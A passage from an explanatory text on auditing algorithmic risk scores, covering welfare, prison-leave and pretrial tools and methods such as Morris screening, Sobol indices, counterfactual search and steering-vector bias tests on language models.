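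Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports the results as positions in a ranking of 30,000 recipients, where those above 27,000 risked investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815. Changing the man to a woman moved the profile up 4,542 places. Adding two children moved it up another 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and money problems 1,959. The resulting profile, which the reporters called Sara, ranked 28,717. A second profile, Yusef, reached 28,746 because of a migrant's language record, a shared flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood and a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects.

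These steps can't be used to rank the inputs, because each one starts from a person whom the earlier steps have changed. In a model built from trees, being male can raise one person's score and lower another's, so a different order could change the size of each step. The places are also approximate, because Lighthouse Reports did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from the average and standard deviation the city supplied.

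The reporters did not get the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not measure permutation importance or check whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud. Some altered records may also have described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Repeating the tests on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city also concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

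### The Spanish prison-leave table

One factor is enough to give a prisoner the maximum risk rating in Spain's prison-leave table, whereas it took several changes to move a typical man into Rotterdam's range for investigation. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* examines the table, which prison staff have used since the 1990s to estimate the risk that a prisoner will not return from leave. The table scores ten factors, including drug dependency, previous offences and foreignness, from 0 to 3 and combines the scores with fixed weights into a percentage. Anything at or above 40 percent counts as high risk.

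Civio, a Spanish news organisation, checked the formula and its values against the book in which the prison authority published them in 1993. A prisoner from outside the European Union with no ties to Spain gets the maximum risk rating even with the lowest score on each of the other nine factors. A one-at-a-time test that started from this case would make the other nine factors look irrelevant, although they matter for Spanish prisoners.

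The evidence behind this factor is thin. The original study covered nearly 1,500 prisoners, of whom only 62 were women and 83 were from outside the EU and had no ties to Spain. The table correctly predicted what prisoners did between 53 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the level of risk.

Civio also read 250 provincial court rulings from 2024 that cited the table. Judges relied on its result in 206 of them, and in 37 of those they overruled the prison's treatment board, which recommends for or against leave. Daniel Amelang, a lawyer, told Civio that courts sometimes list a prisoner's foreign status and high score as two reasons for refusal, even though the foreign status explains the high score.

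The prison authority replied that the table is "just another tool" and that a broader study by the prison's technical team is decisive. It said no reform was under way but did not rule one out. Civio had also asked how often nationality was the only factor scored in high-risk assessments, which would have shown how many ratings nationality alone decided. The interior ministry answered that it could not extract statistics from the table.

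### Amsterdam's additive model

An auditor can see which variables dominate the Spanish table by reading its weights. Amsterdam tried to keep this advantage in Smart Check, a machine learning model that screened welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, and it flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

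Like the mimic models that Tan and colleagues trained, Smart Check adds up values from a separate curve for each input. It then converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with *s* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), so a score of 0.56 corresponds to a sum of 0.24. Suppose an applicant's sum is 0.10, which gives a score of 0.525, and an extra address on file raises the value from the address curve by 0.20. The sum rises to 0.30 and the score to 0.574, so the model flags the application.

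The auditor can measure an input's dominance in several ways from the curves alone. The vertical distance between two points on a curve is how much the sum changes when the input switches between those values. The distance between the curve's highest and lowest points is the most the input can change the sum. The curve's average distance from its mean, taken over all applicants, shows how much the input matters across the caseload. To count changes in risk level, the auditor also needs the applicants' scores, because the curves do not show who is close to 0.56.

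Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) lists previous benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses among the inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Changing an applicant's nationality alone would therefore not have changed the score.

Even so, the first version flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, because the groups differed in the inputs the model did use. The city found the bias in its own tests, reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. In a live 2023 pilot, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Amsterdam shelved the project that November.

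## Testing several variables together

Amsterdam's Smart Check adds up a separate value for each input, so an auditor can predict how two changes will affect the total by adding their separate effects. This method fails when a classifier has an **interaction**, which *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* defines as changing two inputs having a different effect from the sum of the two individual effects. Models built from decision trees usually contain interactions. Risk levels can contain them even if the underlying score is a plain sum, because two changes that are each too small to move the score past a cut-off can do so together.

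In the Ohio pretrial tool, two changes can together raise a defendant's risk level even if neither would alone. Suppose a defendant's only point is for her age at first arrest, which was 20. A recent move or recent drug use alone would raise her score to 2, which is still low risk. Both would raise it to 3, which is medium risk. Changing one input at a time from her baseline would not reveal this effect.

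The size of an interaction between two changes is

*I* = *s*(both) − *s*(first only) − *s*(second only) + *s*(neither)

For the Ohio score, this sum is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the score has no interaction. With low risk coded as 0 and medium risk as 1, the same sum for the level is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the level does have an interaction. An auditor studying levels therefore has to look for interactions in the levels themselves.

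Suppose a clerk made two mistakes in the record of the 12-year-old in the Danish example, entering the child's age as a year too high and recording a notification from 100 days ago as if it came within the past 90 days. Correcting only the age lowers the score from 0.1434 to 0.1322, and correcting only the date lowers it to 0.1318, but both scores are still at level 7. Correcting both mistakes lowers the score to 0.1205, which is level 6.

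The result of a one-at-a-time test depends on the baseline case. If the Ohio defendant had already moved recently, adding drug use alone would have changed her level. The simplest remedy is to test pairs of changes as well as single ones. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 190 pairs, so each baseline case needs 211 runs, made up of one for the baseline, 20 for single changes and 190 for pairs. This still misses effects that need three changes at once, and testing every combination would take 1,048,576 runs.

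### How much a one-at-a-time test leaves out

Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni explain the general problem geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If a model has three inputs, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every possible case is a point in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that just touches the faces.

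That sphere has a volume of (4/3)π(½)³, or about 52 percent of the cube. The share shrinks quickly as inputs are added. For ten inputs it is π⁵/(5! × 2¹⁰), or about 0.25 percent, so at least 99.75 percent of the space is out of reach.

When ten inputs are varied one at a time, all the tested points lie within a sphere that fills about 0.25 percent of the input space. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on a battery model, calls even that figure "a very generous upper bound" on the share tested. The points lie on only a few lines that cross at the sphere's centre. If the ten inputs are yes/no variables, the coverage can be counted exactly, and a one-at-a-time test covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

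This argument shows how little of the space an analyst has tested, but not that the results are wrong. If the score is known to be additive, as in the Danish model, changing one input at a time is enough to predict the score for every combination. The volume also counts all combinations equally, although many corners of the cube match no one in a real caseload. The argument is strongest when the auditor doesn't know the formula and so can't rule out interactions. Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs (*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong*, UABDivulga, 2016).

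Even so, the practice is common. Saltelli estimated that 96 percent of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 had this flaw. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* later reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore the input space properly. The samples differ, so the figures don't show that practice improved.

Analysts may change only one input at a time because this makes it obvious which input caused the result and makes the model less likely to crash. But crashes can be useful to an auditor because they can reveal errors in the model. According to the same review, a global analysis, which changes inputs together, rarely runs without exposing an error.

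### The Morris method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a compromise that still changes one input at a time but does so from many different starting points. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe the method and improve it. For a model with *k* inputs, it works as follows:

1. Rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 and divide it into a few levels, such as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.
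2. Pick a random starting point on this grid and run the model.
3. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run the model again. With four levels, the usual step is ⅔.
4. Leave that change in place, change a different input and run the model again. Continue in random order until every input has moved once.
5. Repeat from a new random starting point, typically 10 to 50 times in all.

Each change gives an **elementary effect**, the change in the score divided by the step that caused it:

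*dᵢ*(*x*) = [*s*(*x₁*, …, *xᵢ* + Δ, …, *xₖ*) − *s*(*x*)] / Δ

The auditor keeps each change in place for the next run, whereas an ordinary one-at-a-time test restores the baseline. The auditor compares each run with the one before it, so the difference still comes from a single input. This helps find interactions. For example, if a sequence starts from an Ohio defendant with neither a recent move nor recent drug use and adds them in turn, the first change will have no effect but the second will change the risk level.

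For each input, the auditor then calculates the mean of its elementary effects (*μ*), the mean of their absolute values (*μ\**) and their standard deviation (*σ*).

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| *μ\** near zero | The input had little effect at any of the points tested |
| *μ\** large, *σ* near zero | The input has about the same effect everywhere |
| *μ\** large, *σ* large | The effect depends on the input's own value, on other inputs or on both |
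| *μ\** large, *μ* near zero | The input raises the score in some cases and lowers it in others |

Morris used only *μ* and *σ*. Campolongo and colleagues added *μ\** because positive and negative effects can cancel out in *μ*. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an input whose opposite effects cancelled out in the partial dependence curve. That input would have a *μ* of about 0 but a *μ\** of 5.

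In the Danish model, *σ* is zero for every input, because each input's effect on the score is constant. If a recent move and recent drug use are each equally likely to be present or absent at each starting point, the elementary effect of a move on the Ohio defendant's risk level is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, so *μ\** and *σ* are both 0.5. When the output has only two levels and the input only two values, *μ\** is the flip rate over random starting points.

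The method's main advantage is that it needs few model runs. With *r* starting points and *k* inputs, it takes *r*(*k* + 1) runs. Ten starting points would take 210 runs for a model with 20 inputs and 3,160 for Rotterdam's model with 315. Auditors can reduce the number of runs further by moving several inputs as a group, but they then learn nothing about the differences between inputs in that group.

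Ten starting points can easily miss something, so Campolongo and colleagues recommend generating 500 to 1,000 possible sequences and running the 10 or so that are furthest apart. The ranking can still be slightly off. In one of their tests, three groups of inputs had true importance of 0.436, 0.429 and 0.393, but the method ranked the 0.429 group last.

A large *σ* also doesn't show whether an interaction or a curved relationship caused it, or which inputs interact. The random starting points must follow the same rules for linked inputs as any other test case.

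### Sobol indices

Variance-based methods measure interactions directly. The auditor lets all inputs vary at once, measures the variance of the output (its average squared distance from the mean) and divides that variance among the inputs. The results are known as Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the output *Y* splits into separate parts:

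V(*Y*) = Σ *Vᵢ* + Σ *Vᵢⱼ* + … + *V*₁₂…ₖ

Here *Vᵢ* is the part due to input *i* alone, *Vᵢⱼ* is the extra part due to the interaction of *i* and *j*, and so on for larger combinations. Dividing each part by V(*Y*) gives indices that are never negative and sum to one, as *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) explains.

Auditors normally report two indices for each input. The **first-order index** is

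*Sᵢ* = V(E(*Y* | *Xᵢ*)) / V(*Y*)

where E(*Y* | *Xᵢ*) is the average output when input *i* has a given value. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we could fix that input. The **total index** also includes every interaction that involves the input:

*Sₜᵢ* = E(V(*Y* | *X*₋ᵢ)) / V(*Y*)

where *X*₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except *i*. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed everything else. An input with a total index of zero can take any value in its range without affecting the output.

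Consider again defendants who have 1 point from other items and are medium risk only if they both moved and used drugs recently. Suppose each condition is true for half of them, independently of the other. A quarter are then at medium risk. With *Y* = 1 for medium and 0 for low, the calculation is as follows:

- The variance of *Y* is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16.
- Among those who moved, the average of *Y* is ½, and among those who did not it is 0. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so the first-order index for a move is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3.
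- Drug use has the same first-order index by symmetry.
- The remaining variance is 3/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 1/16, so the interaction also accounts for 1/3.
- Each total index is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The total indices add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction. A one-at-a-time test starting with neither condition present would have shown no effect for either input.

These shares depend on how common the conditions are. If each is true for a proportion *p* of defendants, the first-order index is *p*/(1 + *p*) and the interaction's share is (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). When only 10 percent have moved and 10 percent have used drugs, each first-order index falls to 9 percent and the interaction rises to 82 percent, although the rule has not changed. An auditor who reports only first-order indices could therefore miss most of the effect of a rule that depends on a combination of rare facts.

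For most classifiers the auditor has to estimate the indices by sampling:

1. Draw two independent sets of *N* random cases, *A* and *B*.
2. For each input *i*, make a copy of *A* in which column *i* comes from *B*. Call the copy *Cᵢ*.
3. Run the classifier on *A*, *B* and all *k* copies.
4. Estimate the variance V from the outputs.
5. Calculate the two indices for each input:

*Sᵢ* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*B*)[*f*(*Cᵢ*) − *f*(*A*)] / V

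*Sₜᵢ* ≈ (1/2*N*) Σ [*f*(*A*) − *f*(*Cᵢ*)]² / V

The sums run over matching rows. If the output is either 0 or 1, the squared difference in the second formula is 1 when redrawing the input flips the level and 0 when it doesn't. The total index is then the flip rate under a random redraw, divided by twice the variance. In the Ohio example, the flip rate is ¼ and the variance is 3/16, so the total index is again ¼ ÷ (2 × 3/16) = 2/3.

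The procedure takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs. With *N* = 1,000, that is 22,000 runs for 20 inputs and 317,000 for Rotterdam's 315. An auditor with the model file can usually do this many runs, but one with limited queries may not be able to. A sensible approach is to use the Morris method to discard inputs with no visible effect, then calculate Sobol indices for the rest.

### What correlated inputs do to the indices

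The split into separate parts assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose that half the defendants have moved and half have used drugs, as before, but that 90 percent of those with one condition also have the other. With the same classifier, each first-order index rises from 0.33 to 0.82, and the two add up to 1.64. Each total index falls from 0.67 to 0.18.

Knowing that someone has moved now also makes it very likely that she has used drugs, so the first-order index for a move includes much of the effect of drug use. The total index falls because once we know whether she has used drugs, we can nearly always guess whether she has moved, which leaves little variance for the move to explain. The first-order index here is more than four times as large as the total index, which could never happen with independent inputs.

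The sampling procedure combines one person's value for an input with another person's values for the rest, which breaks the correlation between them and can produce profiles that no real person could have. The procedure does not detect this problem, and the resulting indices describe how the classifier would behave in an artificial population.

An auditor can avoid some of the difficulty by treating related inputs as one group, such as the two overlapping notification counts in the Danish model. If all nine inputs were independent, age would account for 44 percent of the variance in the score and the 180-day count for 34 percent. With the two counts combined, and recent and older notifications again assumed to be unrelated, notifications account for 43 percent and age for 39 percent. (Grouping does not remove the correlation between age and notifications in the real caseload.)

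Correlation can also give a variable a first-order index above zero even if the classifier doesn't use it. For example, if a bank's model uses postcodes but not race, average scores will still differ by race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The index for race is then misleading if the auditor wants to know how the formula works, but informative if the auditor wants to know who is affected by it.

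### Influence through other inputs

*Auditing black-box models for indirect influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2017) sets out to measure how a variable affects a model's predictions through other, related variables. For example, a bank's model might use an applicant's postcode, which may be correlated with race, but not race itself. A one-at-a-time test of race would find nothing, because there is no race input to change. Removing the postcode would also remove other information about the applicant, such as local house prices.

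Their method leaves the classifier alone and edits the data. To measure the indirect influence of race, the auditor changes the other inputs as little as possible until nobody could predict race from them, and then measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the edited data

For a numerical input, the edit gives the same value to people who have the same rank within their own groups. Suppose the median income is €2,000 in one group and €3,000 in the other. A person with the median income in either group would get €2,500. This removes the gap between the groups but keeps each person's rank within their group, which preserves much of the useful information. If the influence under study is also a number, such as age, the auditor first sorts it into bands.

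Adler and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 invented records in two classes. Input A was the row number, B was twice the row number and C was its negative, so any one of them was enough to predict the class. They trained a decision tree that used only A. A scrambling method from earlier research correctly gave B and C no influence, since the tree did not use them. But when the researchers removed the information in B from the data, the tree changed its answer for 47 percent of records.

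They also audited COMPAS, using ProPublica's data on 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida. Since they could not run COMPAS, they trained two substitutes to predict its low, medium or high rating from ten inputs, including race, age and prior offences. One was a decision tree and the other a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary. Both predicted the rating correctly 63 percent of the time. Removing the influence of race lowered the tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the support vector machine's by 6.

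This fourfold difference between two equally accurate substitute models makes it hard to say how much race influences COMPAS. Race was also an input to both models, so the figures combine its direct and indirect influence. Juvenile charges and age had a large influence in both models, which is better evidence that they influence COMPAS, though both models could be wrong in the same way. The researchers present the audit as a demonstration, not a definitive account of COMPAS.

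The researchers then trained a set of 69 if-then rules to imitate the ratings. Race appeared in 36 of them. For 18 of these, the researchers could find a version that was almost as accurate without using race directly. But race still influenced 50 of the 69 rules, directly or indirectly. Counting the rules that mention race would therefore have overstated how many needed to use it directly and understated how many it influenced.

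The method has limits even when the auditor can run the real classifier. It edits each input separately, so two edited inputs may together still reveal race. The result also depends on the data, since the same model would show less indirect influence of race in a less segregated city. And a large influence does not show that the classifier treats anyone wrongly, because an input that correlates with race may also be a legitimate predictor.

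### Language models

Proxies are harder to find when the input is text. A description of a loan applicant can suggest gender through a name, a job or a turn of phrase, and an auditor can't list all the possibilities. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) compared changes to the text with changes made inside the model. They tested small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions.

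For credit scoring, researchers turned 1,000 German applicant profiles into text and asked each model whether the applicant was a good or bad risk. The score was the model's probability of answering "Bad" divided by its combined probability for the two answers. The text-based test compared female and male versions of each profile.

The internal test removed the stated gender and worked on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

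1. Run the model on sentences with masculine, feminine and neutral associations, and use the differences in its activations to find a direction that represents gender. This direction is the steering vector.
2. For each applicant, remove whatever the activations already contain along that direction.
3. Add the vector back at 11 strengths, from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine), and record the score each time.
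4. Fit a straight line to the scores. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

The researchers also tested a version of the text that left out gender and added a first name. The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks.

| Model | Gender stated in the text | Names given almost only to one sex | Internal change |
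|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama-3.1, stating the applicant's gender had almost no effect, while a strongly gendered name had a large one. An auditor who had only switched "male" to "female" would have missed this. For Fin-Llama3, a version adapted for finance, stating the gender even gave the opposite sign from the other two tests. Qwen is the exception, since the internal test found no more bias than the ordinary one. (The paper gives Qwen's figure for stated gender as −1.30 in one place and −1.78 in another.)

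The sizes in the last column are not strictly comparable with the others. The text tests measure the difference between two groups, while the internal test measures a slope per unit of steering, and the researchers chose that unit from a separate set of sentences. The agreement in sign with the name test is therefore stronger evidence than the larger numbers.

The trial task shows that the measured effect of race can depend on how the text indicates it. The only evidence was a statement by the defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English. With Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, the African American dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. When the text instead said that the speaker was black, the rate was 14.7 points lower than for a white speaker. Two steering vectors for race, built from different datasets, both increased convictions, one by 19.7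 points and the other by 4.6. In the admissions task, two race vectors had opposite effects on Llama-3.1, although both effects were close to zero.

Cyberey and colleagues used Sobol indices to check whether steering for gender changed how the models used other facts. In the credit task, the first-order indices of the five most important inputs changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with 0.02 when the text stated the gender and 0.07 when it included a name. Credit history, length of employment and the state of the applicant's bank account were the top three inputs for all four models.

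These indices also show the effect of correlated inputs. For Fin-Llama3, the top five baseline values are 0.66, 0.18, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 1.15. The sums for Llama-3.1 and Ministral are also above 1. If the inputs were independent, the sums could exceed 1 only through estimation error. The researchers acknowledge that some inputs in the German data, such as age and housing, are correlated.

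The four inputs in the admissions task were the applicant's grades, recommendation letters, extracurricular activities and choice of university. Their first-order indices add up to only 0.51 for Llama-3.1, 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Ministral. If the inputs were independent and the estimates are accurate, interactions account for 28 to 49 percent of the variance. For example, good grades may count for more when the letters are strong. The researchers report no total or second-order indices, so their results don't show which inputs interact or whether steering for gender changes those interactions.

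The internal test also requires full access to the model, and it assumes that a concept such as gender corresponds to a single direction in the activations. Even when the test detects a dependence on gender, an auditor still has to change the text of an applicant's file to find which words trigger it.

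## Searching for small changes that cause large jumps

A small average change can hide a few large jumps. Suppose an auditor changes one input in 1,000 cases and the scores move by 0.005 on average. Every score may have moved by 0.005, or ten scores may have moved by 0.5 while the other 990 stayed the same. A random sample of 100 cases would contain only one of those ten on average, so an auditor needs a targeted search to find them.

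### The smallest change that alters a level

A counterfactual search takes one case and looks for the nearest version of it that gets a different risk level:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to level(*x*′) ≠ level(*x*)

Here *d* is the distance between the baseline case *x* and the changed version *x*′. The method was originally meant to help people understand automated decisions about them under European data protection law. Bambauer and colleagues suggest running it on every person in a dataset and looking for possible jumps where the distances are shortest.

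The smallest change that causes a jump depends on how the auditor measures distance. If the auditor measures each change in standard deviations and adds them up, the smallest for the Danish 12-year-old is being 52 days older, which is 0.03 standard deviations. If the auditor rules out changes to age, the smallest is one more notification from 91 to 180 days ago, which is 0.69 standard deviations.

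Bambauer and colleagues usually prefer to measure the size of an input change in percentiles. A 50 percent rise in income moves an American household from the 14th to the 23rd percentile if it starts at $20,000, but only from the 91st to the 96th if it starts at $200,000. Yes/no inputs have no natural scale, so Bambauer and colleagues would treat every switch as small and leave people to judge whether its effect makes sense. A large effect on a credit score may make sense for a recent bankruptcy, but probably not for filling in the application in capital letters.

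One proposal for flagging jumps automatically is to divide the size of the input change by the size of the output change and flag any ratio below a preset minimum. If a 2-percentile change in income shifts a score by 20 percentiles, the ratio is 0.1. This works for scores but not for risk levels, because an arbitrarily small input change can change the level at a cut-off, so every cut-off would be flagged.

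An auditor who can only query the classifier has to try candidate changes one after another, and failing to find a small change that causes a large jump does not prove that none exists.

### Spikes along one variable

A score can also jump and then return to where it was. Individual conditional expectation curves, which plot one person's score as a single input varies, can reveal such spikes, but a curve computed only at ages 20, 30 and 40 will miss a spike at 33. Models built from decision trees allow an exact scan because they only compare inputs with fixed thresholds, so their output is constant between neighbouring thresholds. If the trees split on age at 40 different values, 41 runs cover every possible age for that person.

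Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call these spikes glitches. In their example, a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. For three increasing values *x*⁻, *x* and *x*⁺ of one input, where the output at *x* is either above both of the others or below both, the size of the glitch is

min(|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁻)|, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)|) / (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)

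With rejection as 0 and acceptance as 1, the admissions glitch has a size of 1/0.1 = 10. A classifier has no glitches if its output only ever rises or only ever falls as each input increases. The Ohio and Danish tools would therefore pass this test, even though their outputs jump at cut-offs.

Chandra and colleagues trained a model on public data to estimate whether a breast lump is malignant. As the number of dents in the cell boundaries increased slightly, the estimate dropped sharply and then rose again for one combination of the other 31 inputs. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

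The researchers argue that glitches are a better target than ordinary flips between similar cases, because many of those flips are legitimate. Their evidence is mixed. A search around 2,200 test cases for another model found 258 flips. In 35 of these, nearby training cases also had different outcomes, so a flip was to be expected. In 137, the nearby cases all had the same outcome. The other 86 had too few nearby cases to tell. Most of the flips they could check were therefore suspicious, and an auditor who looked only for glitches could miss many of them.

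Checking one person's inputs for a glitch is easy, but searching every possible combination of inputs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every model. The researchers' tool could still search most models of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half, and it found glitches in almost every model they examined.

Finding one small change that causes a large jump does not show how common such changes are. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides all possible inputs into regions where the model's output is constant, then counts the sensitive ones. For example, two thresholds on one input and two on another give 3 × 3 = 9 regions. A region is sensitive if changing only the inputs under test, across at most *d* thresholds, can move the score by more than a chosen amount *G*.

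The count of sensitive regions gives every region equal weight, even those that contain no real people, so it cannot replace a flip rate. It is more useful for comparing versions of a model. Naik and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, reduced the number of sensitive regions.

### The largest deviation from a reference model

An auditor can also compare the classifier with a model that experts already trust and look for the case on which the two disagree most. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this the maximum deviation:

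max *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)) over all *x* in *C*

*f* is the model under test, *f*₀ is the reference model and *D* is the size of their disagreement, such as the difference between their predicted probabilities. The reference might be an established credit score or an earlier version of the model that a regulator approved. The set *C* contains every case the model could conceivably be given, even very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. One way to build *C* is to include every case within a radius *r* of a real record.

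The search is simple when the reference is a decision tree and the new model adds up a separate curve for each input. Each leaf, or end point, of the tree gives one fixed prediction. If the inputs can vary independently within a leaf, the auditor can find the new model's highest and lowest predictions there by finding the highest and lowest points of each curve separately. For large collections of trees, the search may yield only upper and lower bounds on the deviation.

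Wei and colleagues tried this on American mortgage data. They imagined a lender that already used a decision tree which its experts considered safe, and that wanted to replace it with an explainable boosting machine, the type of model behind Amsterdam's Smart Check. The search found two kinds of disagreement:

- **The new model was much more favourable** to some applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52 percent of their income. The tree gave them a low probability of approval. All of them had requested a preapproval, which counted strongly in their favour in the new model. An expert might decide that the tree was right and that a preapproval request should not outweigh so much debt.
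- **The new model was much less favourable** to some applicants in a leaf where the tree gave everyone a 65.2 percent probability of approval. Among the real test cases, the largest gap was for an applicant with an income of $77,000, a $415,000 property and a loan worth 95 percent of its value. When the search could also use cases near the real ones, it moved to incomes of at most $28,500, a $120,000 property and a loan of at least the property's full value. With a larger radius, debt payments also rose from 46 to 52 percent of income. Here an expert might prefer the new model, because the tree treats very different applicants alike.

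No mortgage expert reviewed these cases, so the judgements are the researchers' own suggestions. They still show why Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of an error.

In another test, which involved predicting income, the search found an odd dip in the new model's curve for capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip may be an artefact of the data.

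Maximum deviation compares two models on the same case, so it doesn't directly test how one model responds to a small change in that case. It reveals a jump only if the reference model lacks that jump, so two models with the same flaw would appear to agree.

### Prediction sensitivity

The searches described so far run before or between uses of a classifier. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) proposes a measure that can run alongside a classifier and flag individual predictions. The measure estimates whether a prediction would have been different if the person had belonged to another demographic group.

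The method needs a second model, *A*, which predicts a protected characteristic such as sex from a person's other details (and from the characteristic itself, if it is an input). For each person, the auditor calculates the gradient of *A* and of the classifier *F*. A gradient lists how fast a model's output changes as each input changes. The prediction sensitivity is

*PS*(*x*) = |∇*A*(*x*)| · |∇*F*(*x*)|

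The bars make every entry positive, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose the entries for income and postcode are 0.1 and 0.6 in *A*, and 0.5 and 0.2 in *F*. The prediction sensitivity is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.17. Income has a larger effect on the classifier, but postcode contributes more to the prediction sensitivity because it reveals more about the protected characteristic.

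To test the measure on real data, Maughan and colleagues copied each person's record in the training data, switching the sex or race but keeping the outcome the same. They then trained a second classifier on the original and copied records together. When the two classifiers disagreed about someone, the researchers counted the first classifier's prediction as probably unfair. They then checked whether those people had higher prediction sensitivities.

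Each result is the probability, averaged over 30 runs, that a randomly chosen "unfair" case had a higher sensitivity than a randomly chosen "fair" one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

| Data | Characteristic | After 10 rounds of training | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting income) | Sex | 59.3% | 69.9% |
| Adult | Race | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending) | Sex | 79.4% | 77.5% |
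| COMPAS | Race | 78.0% | 75.1% |

The measure is therefore somewhat informative, but an alarm based on it would often be wrong. The test itself may be part of the problem, because the copies changed only the protected characteristic and left related facts, such as occupation, unchanged. Two neural networks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to fairness.

False alarms can arise because *A* picks up correlations that are not causal, and because effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The calculation also requires white-box access to both models.

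Prediction sensitivity does not work for decision trees. A tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero there and undefined at the thresholds. Someone whose income is one euro below a threshold where the predicted risk jumps would have a prediction sensitivity of zero. For these models, an auditor has to actually change the inputs.

### Why every sharp cut-off treats some similar people differently

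All this searching assumes that similar people should get similar results. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made the idea precise in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) and called it individual fairness. For every pair of people *x* and *x*′, it requires

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the probability of a given result, such as a high rating, *d* is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and *L* is the most the probability may change per unit of difference. (The original version sets *L* to 1 by choosing a suitable scale for *d*.)

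A sharp cut-off always breaks this condition if the inputs can vary continuously. Suppose a person with a low rating (*f* = 0) and a person with a high rating (*f* = 1) are a distance *d* apart. If we move from one to the other in *n* equal steps, at least one step must change *f* by 1. The two ends of that step are *d*/*n* apart, so the condition requires 1 ≤ *L* × *d*/*n*, which is false when *n* is larger than *L* × *d*. With *L* = 10 and two people 0.5 apart, six steps are enough.

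Random decisions can satisfy the condition. If the chance of a high rating rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6, two people whose scores differ by 0.01 have chances that differ by at most 5 percentage points. But two people with identical files can get different ratings by luck.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) examines how to replace a randomized classifier with a fixed one. It also defines a looser condition, threshold fairness, which requires |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *τ* whenever *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *σ*. The method picks one fixed classifier at random from a family, and the fairness guarantee covers the family as a whole. The chosen classifier still has sharp cut-offs, so it can give two very similar people different decisions.

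### Which traits make two defendants similar

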